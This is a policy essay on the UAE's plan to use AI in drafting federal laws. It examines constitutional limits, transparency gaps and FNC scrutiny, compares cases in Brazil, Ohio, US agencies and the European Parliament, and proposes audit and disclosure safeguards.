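An emirate's rule can differ from federal law without conflicting with it, though. Suppose federal law limits quarry dust to 100 units and Fujairah limits it to 60. A quarry that meets Fujairah's limit also meets the federal one, so both rules might be valid. If the system flagged the difference as an inconsistency, Fujairah's officials might drop the stricter limit to avoid an argument with the Cabinet. The emirate would then have lost a policy it was perhaps entitled to keep, without any court ruling on the question.

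The government can point to Article 118, which asks the emirates to harmonise their legislation as far as possible. Businesses that operate in several emirates would probably welcome more uniform laws. The General Secretariat also wants legislative bodies across the country to use the same working methods. A good federal drafting system would help a small emirate with few legal drafters. But if every emirate started from drafts by the same system, their laws could converge even where the constitution leaves them free to differ.

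Abu Dhabi has less reason to depend on the federal system because its own government runs the machine-readable rules project and keeps ownership of the data. Smaller emirates may not be able to afford an equivalent, but they have some legal protection. Under Article 99, an emirate's government can ask the Federal Supreme Court to interpret the constitution, so Fujairah could ask whether Article 149 permits its limit. Access to the system's reasoning would help Fujairah prepare the case, but the government has not said whether local bodies could see the instructions behind a flag or a draft.

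### What the public can see

Articles 48 and 61 require the Supreme Council and the Cabinet to deliberate in private. Many democratic cabinets also meet in private, but their bills usually then go to a parliament that debates them in public and can reject them. In the UAE, the FNC's debate is the only stage that the constitution opens to the public, and decree-laws skip it. Going by the minimum figures for 2025, about four out of five new laws were decree-laws.

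Article 86 makes FNC sessions public but allows secret ones at the request of a government representative, the Speaker or one third of the members (14 of 40). Under Article 92, the Cabinet could also prevent a general debate on the AI system by invoking the country's high interests. This power does not appear to cover bills already before the FNC or members' questions to ministers under Article 93, so a member could still raise the subject through either.

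Under Article 80, the President or a deputy opens the FNC's annual session with a speech that covers the bills the government intends to introduce. This gives the public some notice, but a list of subjects is much less useful than a draft.

The UAE has an official platform where people can review and comment on draft laws, but the government's description of it doesn't commit officials to posting every draft there or responding to comments. The description also gives no figures for how many drafts people have reviewed or how many changed as a result, so it isn't evidence that comments influence the law.

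The public can also learn of enacted laws late. The capital market decree-law appeared in the Official Gazette on 14 October 2025, within the two-week limit. The UAE Legislation platform announced it in *UAE Government Issues Two Federal Decree Laws on the Capital Markets Authority* (2026) on 2 January, the day after it took effect. Anyone who relied on that announcement would have had no advance notice, although a lawyer who followed the Gazette would have had about eleven weeks.

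AI could make these gaps matter more. A published law would show the 14-day notice period but not the options the system evaluated, the forecast that persuaded ministers or the instructions that shaped both. Al Hammadi said at Davos that the system would operate within controls that enhance transparency, but the UAE Cabinet's account of her remarks mentions no records that the government would publish.

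Seeing a law is also of limited use to people who cannot safely criticise it. Article 30 of the constitution guarantees freedom of opinion "as provided in law", so the authorities that make the law also decide how far people may criticise it. Schneier and Sanders note that Freedom House, a US organisation that assesses political freedom worldwide, rates the UAE poorly on political rights and civil liberties. FNC members have more protection than the public because, under Article 81, they are not accountable for opinions they express while performing their duties.

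The UAE also used a decree-law to reorganise its media bodies. UAE Legislation's *UAE Government Issues a Federal Decree-Law* (2025) describes a new National Media Authority, which is affiliated to the Cabinet and replaces the UAE Media Council, the National Media Office and the state news agency. One of its aims is to "unify the UAE’s media discourse". A media authority under the Cabinet is poorly placed to encourage independent reporting on how the Cabinet makes law, though the government may mainly want ministries to stop contradicting one another.

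### The case for judging the system by its results

Supporters of the project can reply that people care more about whether laws are clear, fair and useful than about who debated them. Albous and colleagues found that the UAE has a record of getting things done. Al Amir reports that in September 2026 the government announced 92 percent customer satisfaction with its priority digital services. That is the government's own figure, and someone who is pleased with how a licence application went may still object to the law behind it. Albous and colleagues also conclude that efficiency advances social goals only when it is backed by enforceable safeguards.

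The evidence is stronger on public access to the law. The official platform contains more than 1,000 laws and regulations in Arabic and English and lists amendments chronologically. Bayanat's *UAE Legislation* describes it as the General Secretariat's effort to gather all legislation in force in one place. Many countries do this badly. AI could also help keep the texts consistent. For example, a simple check would catch that the first article of the veterinary quarantine law's official English version refers to the law as a "Decree by Law", though it is an ordinary federal law.

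Defenders of Gulf monarchies also point to the majlis, a gathering where people can bring requests and complaints to rulers or other leaders. It can give people a hearing without an election. But a majlis does not normally produce a public record that would let anyone trace a comment to a clause in a federal law, and people's access to a ruler does not give them a right to a reply. Toukan cites Arab Barometer surveys that found falling support for liberal democracy in the Arab world, but these regional findings cannot show whether people in the UAE accept how their laws are made.

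The public platforms, which so far have only been promised, could do more for input legitimacy. Schneier and Sanders call them the most intriguing part of the plan for residents. AI could translate comments from foreign workers, who have no vote, and help officials deal with thousands of submissions. But an AI summary could also obscure an unwelcome complaint. People could check whether this had happened if the government published the comments, with personal details removed, and explained which ones had changed the draft.

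### Whether the FNC would have its own access

The "legislators" who are to use the system may include FNC members. If members used a version that the General Secretariat controlled, the Cabinet's staff might be able to see their questions or decide what the system would answer. A separate version run by the FNC's own secretariat would give members more independence, especially if it used a different AI model.

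Members reviewing the 840 notice periods could ask which companies each rule affected, then look closely at any rule that affected only one company. They could also rerun the government's forecast with different assumptions or, if the Cabinet agreed to share earlier drafts, compare them with the bill. They still could not block the bill, but a member who found the rule written for one construction firm could read it out in a public session and ask the minister to say who had requested it.

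## What other governments' use of AI in lawmaking shows

FNC members can question AI's role in a bill only if they know AI was used. In October 2023 the city councillors of Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, voted unanimously for an ordinance on water meters, and only its sponsor, Ramiro Rosário, knew that ChatGPT had written it. According to The Independent, he gave the text to his 35 colleagues unchanged and did not tell them where it came from. Several committees approved it, and it took effect on 23 November. Rosário revealed its origin six days later, as NDTV's *This City Passed World's First AI-Drafted Law Written By ChatGPT* (2023) reports.

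The policy was mostly Rosário's own. His prompt, which Scottish Legal News' *Brazil* reproduces, asked for a law to stop the water department charging owners to replace stolen meters. ChatGPT supplied the wording and, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024), added some suggestions. To Vima reports that Rosário deliberately chose a boring subject because he expected the bill to pass easily. The unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence of how closely councillors would read a contested AI draft.

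Rosário said the bill would certainly not have reached a vote if he had told his colleagues that he had used ChatGPT. The council's president at first called his conduct a "dangerous precedent", according to Business Today (2023). Schneier and Sanders, writing on Schneier on Security, approve of the way he used ChatGPT but think he should have disclosed it before the vote. The councillors had full power to reject the bill but did not know that ChatGPT had been used. They could still repeal it, and voters could remove Rosário.

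### Ohio's search for rules to cut

Ohio used AI for a narrower task on a much larger body of text. In 2020, the state began using it to search its laws and administrative code, the rules that state agencies make. Chow (2020) reported that staff would then check the results for redundant and outdated rules, at a cost of no more than $1.2 million.

The office of Jon Husted, then Ohio's lieutenant governor, said the project had removed 2.2 million words by the end of 2023, according to Axios' *Ohio uses AI to eliminate unnecessary words in state administrative code* (2024). Husted put the code at about 17.4 million words, which would make the cut about 13 percent. His staff prompted RegExplorer, a tool from the consultancy Deloitte, to find outdated and duplicative sections. Husted (2025), in *AI Can Be a Force for Deregulation*, says the tool found thousands of pages of rules for lottery games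 that no longer existed.

People made the cuts in Ohio, under orders from elected legislators. A 2022 state law required agencies to reduce regulations by 30 percent within three years, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Ohio Is Using AI to Cut Red Tape. DOGE Should, Too* (2024). In one of the largest changes, the Ohio Board of Building Standards adopted new codes that were nearly 610,000 words shorter, according to The Ohio Star. Ohio agencies normally have to give public notice and hold a hearing before they rescind a rule.

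Husted argued for using AI on the grounds that no one person could read the whole code (Statehouse News Bureau, *Artificial intelligence axing outdated terms in Ohio regulatory code*, 2024). This is a good reason to use software, but it also means that few people would notice if an agency deleted a safety rule that only looked redundant. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, had warned that AI review of existing rules might compromise transparency and accountability (her article is summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Robots Reviewing Agency Rules*, 2021). The number of words removed doesn't show whether the deletions were sound, because a useful fire rule counts the same as an obsolete lottery rule.

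### US agencies and two parliaments

The US Department of Transportation has gone further and had AI write rules. In December 2025 it demonstrated a version of Google's Gemini to more than 100 employees, ProPublica reported. The presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations. Gemini's sample looked like a proposed rule but appeared to lack the regulatory text.

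The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. The department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. Some staff feared that they would be left to proofread, and there were fewer of them to do it because the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers.

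*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes a US Treasury tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft regulatory documents. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether public comments support or oppose a proposed rule, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). An agency could use AI both to write a rule and to sort the objections to it.

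In the US, people harmed by a federal agency's rule can challenge it in court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take comments and explain its decision. A court can examine the agency's reasoning, including a bad forecast, and strike down the rule as "arbitrary" or "capricious". By contrast, the UAE's Federal Supreme Court can only test a federal law against the constitution. The comparison is imperfect because US agency rules resemble UAE Cabinet decisions more than UAE statutes, and US courts do not review acts of Congress for good reasoning in the same way.

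But people have to know what to challenge. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues that agencies don't acknowledge using AI in specific rules and that AI-written text can pass undetected. In her abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), she adds that the public already had little idea who wrote regulations. Contractors and outside interests sometimes supplied the text. Courts presume that agencies follow proper procedure, which makes it harder to find out how a rule was written.

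Stan (2026) reports in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* that congressional staff have used Claude and ChatGPT to write bills, and that lawyers in Congress say fixing the results takes longer than drafting a bill themselves. A purpose-built system with a good legal database might do better than a busy staffer with a chatbot. But the UAE's promised time savings could still disappear if specialists had to spend weeks repairing the system's drafts.

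The European Parliament is building a platform that gives members approved access to AI models from several companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs*). It is also preparing rules on AI use. In November 2026 its president, Roberta Metsola, said that AI could help draft amendments but that members must remain personally responsible for legislative decisions (Kitson, 2026, *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*). The Parliament's members, like those of the FNC, cannot formally introduce most laws, but they can block them.

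Banning AI would probably lead people to hide their use of it. In preliminary data from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, a global organisation of parliaments, 88 percent of parliaments reported using AI. *From Shadow to Institutional AI* (Rey, 2026) describes "shadow AI", where members and staff use tools that their parliament has not approved.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What AI wrote | Who knew | Who approves | Who can object or sue |
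|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porto Alegre, 2023 | The whole ordinance | Only the sponsor, until it was in force | Elected councillors and the mayor | Councillors before the vote; courts can review municipal laws |
| Ohio, from 2020 | No new rules; it flagged text to cut | The project was public | State agencies and boards | The public at hearings; people affected, in court |
| US Department of Transportation, from 2025 | Draft rules | Staff involved; agencies do not label individual rules | The department, after White House review | The public in comments; people affected, in court |
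| European Parliament, 2026 | Help with amendments | Depends on the member; rules in preparation | Elected members and national governments | Members can reject a law; EU courts can annul it |
| UAE, planned | Draft laws and forecasts | The plan is public; officials have not promised to label individual laws | Cabinet, President and Supreme Council | The FNC can object to a bill but not block it; emirates can sue and courts can refer cases |

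Hidden authorship and drafts that waste reviewers' time have both occurred where elected members can reject a bill. These problems come from AI and how people use it, so the UAE should expect them too. The FNC's lack of a veto and the public's lack of a direct route to the Federal Supreme Court do not come from AI, and would matter just as much if a civil servant wrote every word. A rule on disclosing AI authorship would not give the FNC a veto. Even with one, the FNC could pass a bill without knowing who wrote it, as Porto Alegre's councillors did.

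### Safeguards for the UAE

Albous and colleagues argue that the UAE delivers AI projects quickly but is weakest on legitimacy and on people's ability to contest decisions. They propose adding independent scrutiny while keeping authority concentrated. Their proposals are meant for automated decisions about people, such as who gets a licence or a benefit, so some fit lawmaking better than others.

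The most useful safeguard would be an independent audit office, set up by statute and in control of its own budget. It could inspect the drafting system's instructions and test whether specialists catch errors planted in drafts. Its annual public report to the Federal National Council (FNC) would give members evidence to put to ministers. The office would also need protection from the government it audited, because a decree-law could change its powers without a vote in the FNC.

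Annual outside audits could be applied to AI-drafted law almost unchanged. Albous and colleagues want government contracts to require vendors to document models and data, record each software version, and retain logs. For automated decisions, they would keep the decision logs until the time for an appeal had passed. A statute has no such deadline, so it would make more sense to keep its drafting records for as long as it remains in force.

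They also propose a public register of high-risk systems, giving each system's purpose, datasets, risk level and a contact person. The drafting system could be listed there, but a single entry would not show which laws it had been used to draft, so the register would also need to link to a separate record for each law.

The 30-day comment period needs a bigger change. Albous and colleagues propose holding it before the government puts a new high-risk system into use. For lawmaking, people would also need to comment on individual drafts, because they can't predict from a description of the software that it will propose 14 days' notice. In the earlier example of a 100-day process cut by 70 percent, a 30-day comment period would take up all the remaining time unless other work continued during it. The government would probably also want an exception for urgent decree-laws. That exception could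 cover most new laws, since decree-laws greatly outnumbered ordinary laws in 2025.

AI also makes public comments harder to interpret. An air pollution authority in Southern California rejected a plan to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it, according to Skerry's *Don't Believe the Hype*. Checking identities would help prevent this, but in the UAE it could also frighten off critics. A post on Notice & Comment, a blog on US regulation, argues that when AI can easily summarise comments and draft replies, a written reply no longer shows that an official thought about the objection. It adds that critics doubt whether officials engaged deeply with comments even before AI, since officials were often attached to their proposals by the time the comments arrived.

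Impact assessments would have to cover both the AI system and the bills it drafts. Albous and colleagues use the term for an assessment of the system before launch and after major updates, with a public summary. This could show whether the system tends to favour large employers, but finding out what a particular notice period would do to workers requires an assessment of the bill. The planned system would forecast those effects itself, so someone outside the Regulatory Intelligence Office should check the forecast.

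The right to an explanation and redress fits lawmaking least well, because a statute contains no individual decision to reverse. The nearest equivalents are published reasons for the law and a right to petition for a change and get an answer.

Albous and colleagues would set aside 5 to 10 percent of documented efficiency savings to pay for oversight. Smart Dubai, the emirate's digital government programme, reports having saved AED 725 million, so the same share of its savings would raise about AED 36 million to 73 million. This is sensible for public services, but an audit office for lawmaking should have a fixed budget, because funding tied to savings would give it a financial reason to accept the government's claims about time saved.

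### How much to disclose

A US advocacy group has already written a good list of questions about the use of AI in rulemaking. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher describes how his organisation, Governing for Impact, asked a federal agency whether it had used AI on a proposed rule. The group asked which product the agency used, how the agency obtained it and what data it was trained on. It also asked what prompts staff entered, what output they received, how they used and checked that output, and whether outsiders had taken part. Ascher accepts that US law may not require agencies to disclose every use of AI.

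For lawmaking, the list should also include the sources the system consulted and the changes people made to its draft. Readers will soon learn very little from the statement "AI helped to write this law" if nearly every parliament and ministry uses AI. A note with the labour bill could instead record that the system proposed 14 days, that it was told to give most weight to hiring, and that specialists rewrote the penalties but did not change the number.

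Governments have good reasons not to publish everything. Prompts may contain legal advice, security information or a minister's half-formed ideas, and officials who expect to see their prompts in a newspaper may turn to private tools that keep no official record. Lobbyists who knew which sources the system used could try to plant material in them. Rosário's prompt takes a few seconds to read, but a system that compares thousands of provisions could produce a log too long for almost anyone to read.

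Abiri (2026) warns in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that disclosure without structure can confuse people, and that exposing failures without a way to fix them can reduce people's trust in an institution. He recommends short explanations for the public and more detailed material for researchers and watchdogs.

The best compromise is to publish a short note with each bill or decree-law, and to include in it the instructions that set the law's aims. Auditors would see the complete record immediately, and the public would see most of it after a fixed period. Officials could withhold sensitive passages, but auditors should be able to check whether they had a good reason.

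### Can openness replace representation?

Abiri defines legitimacy as a widespread belief among people subject to power that those who hold it exercise it rightfully. A government could earn that belief without elections, and openness could contribute a lot to it.

Abiri cites a 2021 study by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which legal form alone made policies seem more legitimate to respondents in China, even when the policy was online censorship. By legal form he means features such as public, stable rules that officials apply consistently. Its effect was smaller than that of fair treatment, which includes giving people a voice. Published rules and regular audits might therefore make people in the UAE more willing to accept AI-drafted law. But if legal form can make censorship more acceptable, acceptance is weak evidence that a law is fair. Abiri calls the danger "legitimacy-washing", where institutions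 publish rules and hold consultations that constrain nobody.

A stronger argument for openness is that representation does not guarantee scrutiny. Elected councillors in Porto Alegre passed a law without knowing that AI had written it. Most people in the UAE are foreign residents, and few democracies would let them vote in national elections either. A right to see the reasons for a law and get a reply to an objection might help them more than a stronger Federal National Council, which only citizens could elect.

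But an audit cannot determine what a law should aim to do. An auditor could confirm that the system followed its instructions, that its forecast was sound and that specialists read every clause, but not whether hiring should count for more than job security. Dooling argues that AI systems can't make such value-laden choices and that having a person sign off on their work falls short of what agencies owe the public. In a representative system, people who disagree with a choice can try to elect someone else. A worker in the UAE could not vote out whoever chose the 14-day rule, even if full disclosure identified them.

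In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) similarly argues that publishing the principles behind an AI system can make it less opaque, but that a company cannot give those principles public authority by writing them on its own. Unlike a company, the UAE Cabinet has constitutional power to propose laws. Its supporters could also point out that Abiri wants rules to come from institutions that a society already recognises as authoritative. But he also asks for credible representation, public proceedings and a duty to respond to what people say, whereas the Cabinet and Supreme Council deliberate in private.

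His solution is to let the public help write the principles. AI could make this easier by translating and summarising what people say. However, Reber (2025) cautions in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* that researchers are much better at judging a translation than a summary of a political debate. Reber also thinks that many civic platforms give people improved surveys rather than the chance to deliberate that they need.

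The UAE could try this without changing its constitution. Before the system drafted a labour law, the government could publish the proposed balance between hiring and job security and let workers and employers debate it. The Cabinet could still reject their views, but it should have to publish its reasons before anyone asked the system how many days the law should specify.
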